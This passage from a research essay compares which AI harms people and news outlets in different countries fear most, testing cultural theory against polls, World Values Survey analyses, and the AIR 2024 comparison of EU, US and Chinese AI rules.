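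Nationality accounts for little of the variation in individuals' views on AI. The International Social Survey Programme asked about 42,000 adults in 29 countries three questions about AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that differences between countries made up about 5 to 7% of the variation in the answers, and differences between people in the same country made up the rest. Some of the variation within countries comes from careless answers and passing moods, so it overstates how deeply people in the same country disagree.

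National averages can still differ visibly when 5 to 7% of the variation lies between countries. On average, about 60% of adults worried that AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. If 6% of the variation lies between countries, and countries follow a bell curve, then in about two-thirds of countries between 49% and 70% of adults should be worried. The actual extremes were about 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines. But in about 46% of random pairs of one Finn and one Filipino, either both people would be worried or neither would.

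### Which harms do people put first?

YouGov came closest to measuring how people rank AI harms. It asked people in nine countries whether AI had so far had a good or bad effect on each of 17 areas, and subtracted the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones. Job security had the worst average score, but its scores also varied most between countries. It scored −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

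In all nine countries, people gave negative scores to AI's effect on news and the media, national democracy, older people, peace and security, and dating and romance. At least these five areas must therefore have ranked below job security in Italy and Spain, although job security had the lowest average score across the nine countries. So the countries differed in how they ranked the harms as well as in their overall mood. Germans were also unusual in giving AI's effect on fighting crime a score of +39, while no other country's score was above +14.

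The difference over jobs nearly disappears when the question is about the future. YouGov also asked whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created. In every country the most common answer was that it would, given by between 45% and 66% of people. Italians and Spaniards apparently thought that AI had not hurt job security yet but would. Answers about expected harm may be a closer measure of fear than answers about harm so far, which may reflect how far employers have already adopted AI.

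Most of the other differences YouGov found were in the level of worry. Australians, Americans, Britons and Canadians tended to be more negative than Western Europeans across all 17 areas. They were also more likely to worry about AI's effect on their own future careers (33–36% versus 21–28%), though most people in both groups were not worried.

Bautista and colleagues also help separate the level of worry from the ranking of harms, because they asked about jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. Filipinos were the most worried or uncomfortable about all three, a difference in level. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to the average on robot surgery, which about half of all respondents said would make them uncomfortable. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than average with both the cars and the surgery. However, the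 questions about cars and surgery were about accepting a particular machine, and someone can refuse to ride in a driverless car without thinking crashes are a bigger problem for society than unemployment.

Loss of control is harder to rank because its position depends on what pollsters compare it with. In Public First's poll, according to Zhang and Johnson, job losses, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears about AI, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". Those results pool all fifteen countries, so they don't show whether people in Japan and Nigeria, for instance, rank loss of control the same way. YouGov asked people for the three most likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% in each country included AI or robots, while 53–65% included nuclear war. People can fear loss of control more than other AI harms and still consider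 it less dangerous than nuclear weapons. The seven-point range also suggests little disagreement among Western countries about the risk of extinction from AI.

Single-country polls cannot complete the ranking because they offer people different lists of harms. In *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), by the Safe AI Campaign, which favours regulation, the top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), they were misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, while fewer people worried about threats to human civilisation. Jobs and privacy appear in both lists, and the absence of misinformation from the Australian one may reflect the choice of questions. Concern about jobs is also growing in the United States, where the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64%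 in 2024 to 71% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The theory associates fear of disorder with hierarchists, but the fear also exists in Britain, which commentators usually call individualist. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports how common it is. The researchers linked this fear mainly to the future of work, so people may be more worried about the anger of those who lose their jobs than about defiance of authority. We can't tell whether one in five is a lot without answers to the same question from China or Japan.

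The largest gap in these comparisons is harm to children. None of them ranks it against other AI harms, so they can't show whether it worries people more in some countries than in others.

### What do newspapers report?

News coverage offers another way to compare harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI, downloaded automatically from outlets in 27 countries and published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each negative effect, and assign it to a category. This gave them 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles.

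The researchers labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand to check GPT-4o's work. The model was unreliable in some categories, so they analysed only six. In each of these, it had found at least 70% of the cases that people had identified. An article could count in more than one category.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, including lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
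| Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, including over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material and sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risks, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

The first two categories ranked first and second in all six regions that the researchers compared. The shares of the other categories varied somewhat by region. Content safety, the nearest category to harm to children, appeared in 15.6% of articles from the Middle East but only 6.2% of those from Asia. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of articles from Europe and 6.7% of those from North America.

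This agreement is less impressive because the categories are broad. "Societal risks" covers both a story about factory workers losing their jobs and one about a faked election speech, so two regions could have quite different fears and still put the category first. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas of what is newsworthy, and the technology industry's influence on coverage, may also have led English-language outlets towards the same stories.

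The same three researchers compared individual countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They downloaded 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and GPT-4o found negative effects in 12,385 of them. This time they used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. With these categories, GPT-4o scored 0.90, up from 0.60 in the 27-country study, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The two studies are not independent evidence, because they drew on the same database over the same period.

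The shares of articles for four of the seven categories were:

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
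| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The amount of coverage each harm receives ranks differently across countries. Outlets in the United States and South Africa wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Those in the other four countries wrote most about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and targeted manipulation, though in Britain the gap was only about one percentage point. Discrimination and toxic content came second in Israel and third or fourth elsewhere. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid may explain the attention to this category in Israel and South Africa. If so, observable politics and history are enough to explain the difference, without appealing to a worldview.

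Failures and limits of AI systems themselves, a category that includes dangerous capabilities, received the most attention in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Privacy and security was the only category where the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, was the least covered category in every country. News about loss of control may fall under either system failures or human-computer interaction, so it has no single place in the table.

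### Does nationality matter more than politics?

The six-country study also divided American outlets by political slant, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so we can compare differences between countries with political differences within the United States. The second column below shows the average difference between countries across all fifteen pairs, in percentage points. The third shows the difference between left-wing and right-wing American outlets, also in percentage points.

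| Category | Average gap between two countries | Gap between left and right in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Deliberate misuse | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Misinformation | 2.8 | 0.8 |

In three of the four categories, the political gap was larger than a typical national one. The order of the categories also differed between American right-wing and left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse (43.1% of their articles), then discrimination and toxic content (36.1%), then social, economic and environmental harm (25.7%). Israeli outlets had the same order. American left-wing outlets covered social, economic and environmental harm slightly more than misuse, and covered discrimination much less than either.

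This comparison slightly favours politics over nationality as an explanation, because it sets the two ends of American politics against whole countries, whose averages blend their own left and right. Outlets at the two ends of the scale published only about 18% of the American articles, and the right-wing ones published fewer than 500. The pattern was different nearer the centre, where right-leaning but moderate outlets covered social, economic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. Still, an outlet's politics would often predict which AI harms an article describes at least as well as the outlet's country would.

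The numbers also group together articles that disagree about what the harm is. Right-wing and left-wing outlets described different kinds of discrimination, which may explain why right-wing outlets wrote more about it, even though in theory egalitarians should care about it most. The right-wing articles complained of AI that was biased against conservatives or that depicted America's founders as people of colour. The left-wing articles described mortgage software that treated applicants of colour unfairly and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. The outlets also differed over misuse. One fear on the right was that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinions, while one on the left was that extremists would use it to spread conspiracy theories. Norwich residents had disagreed in this way about cars, with some thinking of crashes and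 others of exhaust fumes.

Loss of control is a better test, because individualists would be expected to dismiss talk of catastrophe as an excuse for regulation. In the United States, stories about human extinction and loss of control over civilisation were more typical of right-wing outlets, while left-wing ones emphasised unreliable AI and weak safeguards. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. These results don't fit the prediction if the right is made up of individualists, but hierarchists also tend to be on the right, and they would have more reason to worry about machines that disobey. Editors may also run stories about extinction because readers click on them.

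The regional figures for political slant are much weaker evidence. In Oceania, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 23.1% of right-wing articles, the highest share for any group, and societal risks in 61.5%. Three and eight articles out of thirteen would give those percentages. The researchers acknowledge that right-wing outlets were only a marginal part of the sample there, so one more article could have changed the result considerably.

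### Who and what is missing?

Both news studies cover only articles in English. That is reasonable for Australia, but English-language outlets in India or Israel serve an unusual part of the population or readers abroad. Former British colonies are also probably over-represented among countries with an English-language press. The 27-country study has no articles from Latin America, and the six-country one has none from China. Even in Britain and the United States, the program that collected articles could rarely get past paywalls. It retrieved the text of only 17.5% of the articles the researchers wanted for the six-country study, and the missing ones may have come disproportionately from subscription newspapers. About 64% of the articles that described negative effects were American, so the figures for the other countries are less certain. The samples end in October 2024, and later AI incidents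 could have changed the ranking of harms.

The polls have a different problem. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to over-represent young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a 47-country survey on AI at work, in which Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. The survey team found that differences between countries remained after it adjusted for age and education. That makes the differences more believable but doesn't fully solve the problem, because villagers who answer online surveys may have little in common with those who never use the internet.

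Pew's face-to-face interviews reach people without internet access, but in 2025 Pew used them mostly in middle-income countries and telephoned people in most of the rich ones. If people are more polite about new technology in person than by phone, middle-income countries will look more optimistic than they are. This can't fully explain the differences between countries, since Brazilians were among the most concerned in person and South Koreans among the least concerned by phone.

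The surveys that Bautista and colleagues used were also conducted at different times, from late 2022 to early 2026. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so people in some countries may have answered before they had used a modern chatbot, and people in others after they had used one for years. Some of the apparent differences between countries may therefore reflect when people were surveyed.

Translation affects levels of worry more than rankings. "Nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in another, which would change how many people agree that AI makes them nervous. But if a pollster uses the same word for every harm, the order of the harms should stay roughly the same. National habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale also affect levels more than rankings. A poor translation of one item, such as "loss of control", could move that item up or down the list. Pollsters can check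 for this by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the original question, translate it back.

In China, people's stated optimism about AI may conceal fear. The government promotes AI as a national priority, and some people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger or on a website that might record their answers. Ipsos asks people directly, but researchers can test for such reluctance with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I am afraid of where AI is taking us". People report only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it.

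Comparing China with nearby democracies is a rougher check. Indonesians were about as excited about AI as the Chinese in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and South Koreans were the least concerned people in Pew's. People in both countries can criticise technology policy fairly safely, so this kind of enthusiasm can arise without censorship. Fear of speaking openly may still add to it in China, but these polls can't show by how much.

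A more basic problem is that Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, so a resident of Shanghai could find these exciting and still believe that a future system might escape human control. The national figures for China do not cover AI's larger dangers, although one survey of students at two Beijing universities did ask about them.

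## Do cultural values explain who worries about AI?

Polls can show that opinions of AI differ between countries, but to find out whether culture is the reason, researchers also have to measure people's values. Several teams have done this and found that values predict part of a person's overall opinion of AI, though not always in the direction that cultural theory implies. Their studies provide much less evidence about which harms people with different values fear most.

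### Individualists and egalitarians in the United States

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test within one country. In April and May 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults online, along with 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. They treated the students as experts because most already worked in computing. Everyone answered questions about their values before seeing any mention of AI, then gave their opinions of AI in general and of particular uses, including predicting crime, diagnosing disease, automating work and controlling weapons.

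The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with four statements each, adapted from Kahan's scales. Kahan's short questionnaire mixes statements for and against each value, but in two small pilot surveys the mixture gave unreliable scores, so the researchers kept only the statements in favour. They also analysed the two values separately instead of combining them as Kahan does.

This survey has no separate scales for hierarchists and fatalists. Someone who rejects the egalitarian statements might value rank, dislike redistribution or think that equality is hopeless. Researchers therefore can't use the survey to test whether hierarchists worry most about disorder, or whether fatalists lack a stable ranking of dangers.

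O'Shaughnessy's team analysed the answers with a path model, a set of regressions estimated together. The model assumes that people's values and demographic traits affect how much they expect AI to benefit themselves and society. It also assumes that values, traits and expected benefits all affect support for using AI, for managing it carefully, and for government regulation. A value can influence support directly, or indirectly by changing the benefits a person expects. The direction of these effects is an assumption, because a model with some of them reversed could fit the answers equally well.

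The model included two other "cultural values", general risk aversion and techno-scepticism. The table shows how much of the variance in the American public's opinions the model explained with all four values, and how much it explained without the paths from values to opinions.

| Opinion | Variance explained with the four values | Variance explained without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
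| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Including values at least doubled the variance explained for four of the five opinions, adding 12 to 15 percentage points. It made little difference to support for using AI, probably because the model could already predict that from the benefits people expected. The gains are far larger than the 3.4% that Sjöberg found for risk ratings in Fresno, but it is unclear how much of them to credit to cultural theory. Only two of the four values, individualism and egalitarianism, come from that theory, and the percentages don't separate their contributions from that of techno-scepticism. The techno-scepticism scale asks people whether technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees is unlikely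 to favour AI.

Individualists expected more benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used, as the theory predicts. Egalitarians were also more favourable, contrary to the theory and to findings on many other technologies. Among the public, egalitarians even supported AI weapons more than other people did, although egalitarian students supported them less.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken some social hierarchies. They also suggest that support for weapons may have come from the survey's description, which mentioned that they could put fewer soldiers in danger. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The survey was conducted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and introduced AI with examples such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. Egalitarians who liked that description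 may think differently about AI now that a few very large companies dominate it.

Individualist Americans tend to favour AI, but the students did not fit this pattern. On average they were about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public, yet they rated AI's benefit to themselves about one point higher on a five-point scale. Their training, jobs and incomes evidently mattered more than this one value.

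Cultural theory also predicts that fears of different dangers will occur together. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* tested this by sorting 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group (43%) was concerned but pragmatic, while 29% were extremely alarmed. Groups that worried more about AI also rated local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. The study presents this as evidence for cultural theory, but the same pattern would also appear if some people simply worry more about everything. Douglas and Wildavsky's more distinctive claim is that people who fear one danger will overlook another. The study used political ideology and demographic traits to predict people's groups, and did not include worldview scales.

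### Values and opinions of AI in 24 countries

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, October 2026) is a much larger analysis of provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 country samples, including the United States, Sweden, Japan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Peru. China and the United Kingdom are absent, so the results can't help explain why those two governments test for different things.

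The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% of respondents had not heard of AI, and some others gave no opinion. Of the 33,803 who chose an answer, 57% said it is good.

Flanders and Nungsari first trained a machine-learning model to predict this answer from 287 other pieces of information about each person. Given two randomly chosen people, one who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model could tell which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

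The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. The researchers also built ten models for each country, each using a different random part of the data. Optimism about science was among the ten strongest predictors in at least half of the models in 20 of the 24 countries. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, was in the top ten that often in only five countries. Two top-ten lists typically shared only about four predictors, so it would be unwise to conclude from them that, say, Japanese opinion depends on one value and Peruvian opinion on another.

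This result could be called nearly circular, since AI is part of science and technology. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI raises its own concerns, such as surveillance and decisions made without people, so someone can welcome science in general and still dislike AI. They are right, but optimism about science is closer to an opinion about technology than to the beliefs about how society should be organised that cultural theory says lie behind people's fears. Removing the science question lowered the model's score only from 76.9% to 74.7%, because other answers contained much of the same information. People who were comfortable with experts making decisions, had been to university, used email or were open to immigration also tended to view AI more favourably.

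The researchers then took an approach closer to cultural theory, which groups people into types. A computer program sorted the respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position. It did not use their opinions of AI, because groups formed partly from those opinions would inevitably differ in them. Seven of the profiles appear below, with the researchers' labels simplified.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Share calling AI good, among those with an opinion |
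|---|---|---|
| Secular individualists with little confidence in institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Religious traditionalists active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Religious mainstream | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| People who trust institutions and join civic groups | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Secular, cosmopolitan liberals | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Disadvantaged people who value order and participate little | 8.3% | 53.1% |
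| Religious social traditionalists | 8.8% | 49.1% |

The secular individualists were the most favourable, as cultural theory would predict. Religious profiles ranked both near the top and at the very bottom, and the order does not run consistently from secular to religious or from modern to traditional. The cosmopolitan liberals were less favourable than the average respondent, although many people would expect them to embrace new technology.

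Differences between profiles accounted for just 0.70% of the variance in whether people called AI good or bad. If we picked one person at random from the most favourable profile and one from the least favourable, they would give the same answer about half the time. In about 32% of pairs, only the person from the more favourable profile would call AI good, and in about 19%, only the person from the less favourable profile would.

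Which profile people fell into depended on technical choices and on how many people each country contributed. When Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers from every country, many people moved to a different profile, but differences between profiles still accounted for only 0.81 to 1.01% of the variance. The weak relationship therefore does not depend on one particular way of sorting people.

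Values explain more of people's opinions of AI than the eleven profiles do, which is less than 1%. Sorting 41,000 people into eleven profiles discards most of what they told the survey, and values still mattered within the profiles. Among the secular, cosmopolitan liberals, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science was about 17 percentage points more likely to call AI good. But a person's general type did not predict their opinion of AI well. This is a problem for cultural theory, although none of the eleven profiles was designed to match its four worldviews.

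The profiles also seem to explain less than nationality does. In the international survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed, differences between countries accounted for about 5 to 7% of the variation in opinions of AI. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries were different, but it suggests that most of the difference between countries does not come from different mixtures of these eleven types.

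### Does a value have the same effect everywhere?

If a worldview produces the same fears everywhere, a model trained on how values relate to opinions of AI in some countries should be able to predict opinions in another. Flanders and Nungsari tested this for each of 24 countries by training a model on the other 23. These models averaged 65.4% on the same measure, where guessing scores 50%. A comparable model scored 76.0% on new people from countries that were in its training data.

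Scores varied widely around the average. The best score for a left-out country was 74.7%, and the worst was 48.2%, slightly below guessing. Scores were under 55% in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

When the researchers separately sorted the countries into three groups by their values, these same four formed a religious and traditional group. People there were the least optimistic about science, yet 65.7% of those with an opinion called AI good, the highest share of any group. Within these countries, people who were more optimistic about science were not clearly more favourable to AI. In the most secular group, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. A model based on the link between optimism about science and support for AI in other countries would therefore have predicted attitudes in Egypt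 or Morocco poorly.

The survey method may explain some of these results. Many people in Egypt and Indonesia didn't choose between good and bad, so those who did may be unusual. Translation could also have changed the meaning of the questions. Still, the results fit Kahan's view that the same worldview need not lead to the same fears in every country. They fit less well with a single table of predictions for the whole world.

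The country grouping also casts doubt on the usual labels for the United States (individualist), Sweden (egalitarian), and Japan and Singapore (hierarchist). Flanders and Nungsari's method put all four in the same secular group, along with Canada, Greece, Taiwan and others. Three groups are too few to capture every difference, but they should have shown a sharp division of these four countries into three worldviews.

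### National scores can reverse the result

Other researchers use national scores for culture, usually Hofstede's, instead of measuring each person's values. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) does this with 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, written by 1.6 million people from 117 countries. An OpenAI language model classified each tweet as positive, neutral or negative toward ChatGPT and, where possible, identified people's country and occupation from their profiles. About half the tweets were neutral, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones.

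People in more individualist countries joined the discussion earlier but were modestly more negative. If a country with the average mix of tweets scored 50 points higher on Hofstede's hundred-point individualism scale, about 24% of its tweets would be negative instead of 18%. People in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were slightly less likely to be positive, but no more likely to be negative.

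O'Shaughnessy's team found the reverse among Americans, with individualists more favourable to AI. Both results can be correct, because one compares people and the other compares countries. Individualist countries may have more critics of AI for reasons unrelated to the critics' own individualism. Concluding from the national scores that individualists dislike AI would be an ecological fallacy.

The use of Twitter data could also explain some of the pattern. Where few people use Twitter, those who do may be unusually keen on technology, and governments in some countries restrict access. Occupation mattered too. People in jobs that require a lot of mathematics were more positive about ChatGPT, while those in jobs that require a lot of writing were less positive and joined the discussion later. The debate became more critical over those two months mainly because more sceptical people joined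 it. A country's mood can therefore shift over a few weeks without anyone changing their values or even their opinions.

Power distance, or acceptance of unequal power, is the Hofstede dimension closest to hierarchy, and it had no significant relationship with people's opinions of ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out in societies that accept steep ranks, where some people could welcome ChatGPT as a support for authority while others fear it as a threat. They may be right, but the same explanation could have been given for any result.

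A survey of 20 countries by S. Wang (2025), which included Hofstede's scores, found that demographic traits influenced people's opinions of AI the most. According to *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, men, younger people and the better educated were more positive. If that is right, two countries with identical cultures could still differ in their average opinion of AI because one has a younger population.

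### Do values predict which harm people fear?

Calling AI bad for humanity, or criticising ChatGPT in a tweet, doesn't show which harm a person has in mind. Two of the comparative studies, however, included questions about particular harms.

Wilczek and colleagues used answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries, collected in November 2019 by Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Interviewers showed people a list of possible problems with AI and asked which, if any, concerned them. Half chose unclear responsibility, such as when a self-driving car has an accident, 44% chose discrimination, and 39% chose having nobody to complain to when something goes wrong. People who chose one of these were somewhat less likely to choose another, so the answers reflect priorities as well as general worry.

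After adjusting for age, education, politics and other factors, the researchers found that people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry about unclear responsibility and about having nobody to complain to, but no more likely to worry about discrimination. It makes sense that people who dislike ambiguity would want to know who is in charge.

The evidence for a cultural effect is weaker than 7,855 answers suggest, because they come from only ten countries, which provide at most ten scores for uncertainty avoidance. The researchers also adjusted for the type of media system, dividing the countries into five pairs. This removes the differences between pairs, so the estimated effect of culture rests on comparisons within them, such as Poland with the Czech Republic and France with Italy. Britain and Ireland have the same score, so their pair contributes nothing.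 The widest gap within a pair is between Poland and the Czech Republic. According to the estimate, a gap of that size would raise the share of people worried about having nobody to complain to from 39% to about 46%. Before any adjustment, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and this worry was only 0.02. With so few comparisons, almost any other difference between paired countries could explain the estimated effect.

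National uncertainty avoidance had no direct relationship with wanting public intervention, and people in countries with higher scores were, if anything, more willing to leave AI's ethical problems to industry. People who worried about having nobody to complain to were more likely to want public intervention and less likely to think that industry could deal with these problems itself. Those who worried about unclear responsibility were more likely to choose either solution. Worry about discrimination had the strongest link with wanting public intervention, but it was the one concern that uncertainty avoidance didn't predict.

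In the same regressions, political orientation predicted concern about discrimination, although the national culture score did not. People on the left were more likely to worry about discrimination, which fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory better because this harm should mainly alarm egalitarians. For an otherwise average person, the estimated chance of choosing it was about 51% at the far left and 38% at the far right. People on the right were slightly more likely to choose the other two concerns. The researchers included politics only as a control, and left-wing politics is not the same as an egalitarian worldview, but it is the survey's closest measure of one.

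In the American survey, conservatives were less supportive of AI in general than liberals were, but more supportive of using it to predict crime and control weapons. This is a similar hint about hierarchists, since we might expect people who want authorities to keep order to favor those uses. But the survey had no separate scale for hierarchy, so the researchers couldn't check whether a taste for rank and order explained this difference. Supporting a use of AI is also not the same as ranking its dangers.

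Brauner and colleagues ran a far smaller survey that covered far more possibilities. They recruited 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, mostly through personal contacts, and asked each to rate 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted these ratings to scales from −100 to +100.

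The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit on average, and their overall judgements were much more positive (+20, compared with −12 for the Germans). The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. In the Chinese ratings, risk and benefit mattered about equally to the overall judgement of a statement. In the German ratings, benefit mattered about twice as much as risk, even though the Germans saw more risk. Some of the average risk ratings bear directly on the predictions for AI:

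| Within ten years, AI… | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 6.7 | 70.4 |
| divides society | −28.6 | 30.3 |
| prefers certain groups of people | −3.7 | 45.8 |
| supervises people's private lives | 40.0 | 72.7 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 3.5 | 18.4 |

The German and Chinese participants differed in which risks worried them, as well as in their overall level of worry. The German participants rated loss of control far riskier than the average statement, while the Chinese participants rated it about average. The Chinese participants considered dividing society much less risky than most of the other statements, which is surprising if Chinese culture makes people especially afraid of disorder. They gave the highest possible risk rating to criminals misusing AI.

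However, only about a dozen people from each country rated any one statement, so a single person moving from one end of the scale to the other could shift an average by about 17 points. The German participants even rated AI that increases social justice as riskier than AI that humans can't control, which suggests that chance or misunderstanding affected individual ratings. Both groups were also young and highly educated. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and put more trust in the averages across all of them. Those averages describe overall attitudes, and the study used country of origin instead of measuring values.

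None of these studies both measured people on all four worldviews and had them rank AI's harms. A hierarchist who wants chatbots to stop spreading rumours and an egalitarian who wants companies to stop using biased hiring software might both tell the World Values Survey that AI is bad for humanity. Researchers would count their answers as agreement, although they would ask a government to test for different failures.

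## Which AI harms do the laws of the EU, the United States and China name?

Officials who write rules for AI usually have to specify which harms they mean, while a survey respondent can call AI bad for humanity without saying why. The officials' choices are evidence about governments rather than citizens. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), provides the most detailed comparison of these choices. It covers the rules in mid-2024 for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The study is now partly out of date because the EU has since added detail to its law and the American document it covers is no longer in force.

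### How AIR 2024 turned laws into a list

The researchers collected eight government documents: the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and five sets of Chinese rules. They added 16 policies from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu. These policies list what customers may not do with the companies' models.

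The team read every document line by line, without using language models, which might have invented risks. They recorded each risk they found, compared it with similar passages and reworded it so that each risk had one name throughout. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of several professions, including accountancy. The team recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both companies named, and accounting as one that only Google named.

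The team sorted 314 detailed risks into 45 broader categories, such as fraud and hate speech. They paired every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which produced 72 of the risks, and paired three discriminatory activities with 20 personal characteristics, such as age and religion, which produced another 60. These combinations make up 42% of the list, so the 45 categories are a better basis for comparing governments.

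None of the 45 categories is about AI that escapes human control. The closest is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which covers putting AI in charge of things like power grids and nuclear plants. Biden's order, however, listed the ability to evade human oversight through deception as one mark of a dangerous model, and the preamble to the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves. AIR 2024 concentrates on uses that companies forbid and leaves out their separate policies on which dangerous abilities should delay a model's release, which may be why it has no category for loss of control.

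### What did each government name?

| | Documents | Categories named, out of 45 | A category that only this government named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 23 | Exploiting vulnerable groups |
| United States | 1 | 20 or 16 | Disempowering workers |
| China | 5 | 23 | Disrupting social order |

The American count is uncertain because AIR 2024 gives it as 20 in one place and 16 in another.

China's unique category, "disrupting social order", fits cultural theory best. It contains twelve detailed risks, including subverting state power, damaging the state's honour, inciting unlawful demonstrations, and promoting cults or "feudal superstitions". According to the theory, a hierarchist government would put these harms first, and Chinese chatbot developers have to test for many of them. Of the nine companies, only the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Baidu, prohibited such uses.

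The American category fits much less well. Biden's order warned against AI that worsens job quality, weakens workers' rights or subjects workers to excessive surveillance. This is an egalitarian complaint about employers' power, yet commentators usually call the United States individualist. None of the companies' policies mentioned this category, and it may not be unique to the United States. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test the team later built from the list, says that the EU's AI Act also prohibits disempowering workers. "Prohibits" is too strong for most of what the Act does here, but the Act classifies AI that employers use to recruit, monitor or dismiss people as high-risk and imposes duties on those who make and use it.

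The EU category comes from the Act's ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The researchers filed it under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", next to hate speech. This is an odd place for it, since the ban is mainly about manipulating vulnerable people, and a company could break it without expressing a hateful opinion about anyone.

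A law can also name a harm without requiring anyone to prevent it. Many of the EU's 23 categories come from recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but aren't binding. When the researchers counted only harms subject to mandatory requirements under the AI Act, 7 categories remained. The later paper lists 11 categories that the Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable. These counts differ even though the two papers describe the same law and share many authors, so a difference of a few categories between two governments could easily come from how the researchers classified the legal texts.

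### How much do the lists overlap?

AIR 2024 reports that seven categories appear in the rules of all three governments, but then lists ten:

- privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan
- unsafe operation of machinery or infrastructure by AI
- legal, medical and other professional advice
- misrepresentation, such as passing off a chatbot as a person
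- unfair market practices
- violations of specific rights, such as intellectual property
- other crimes

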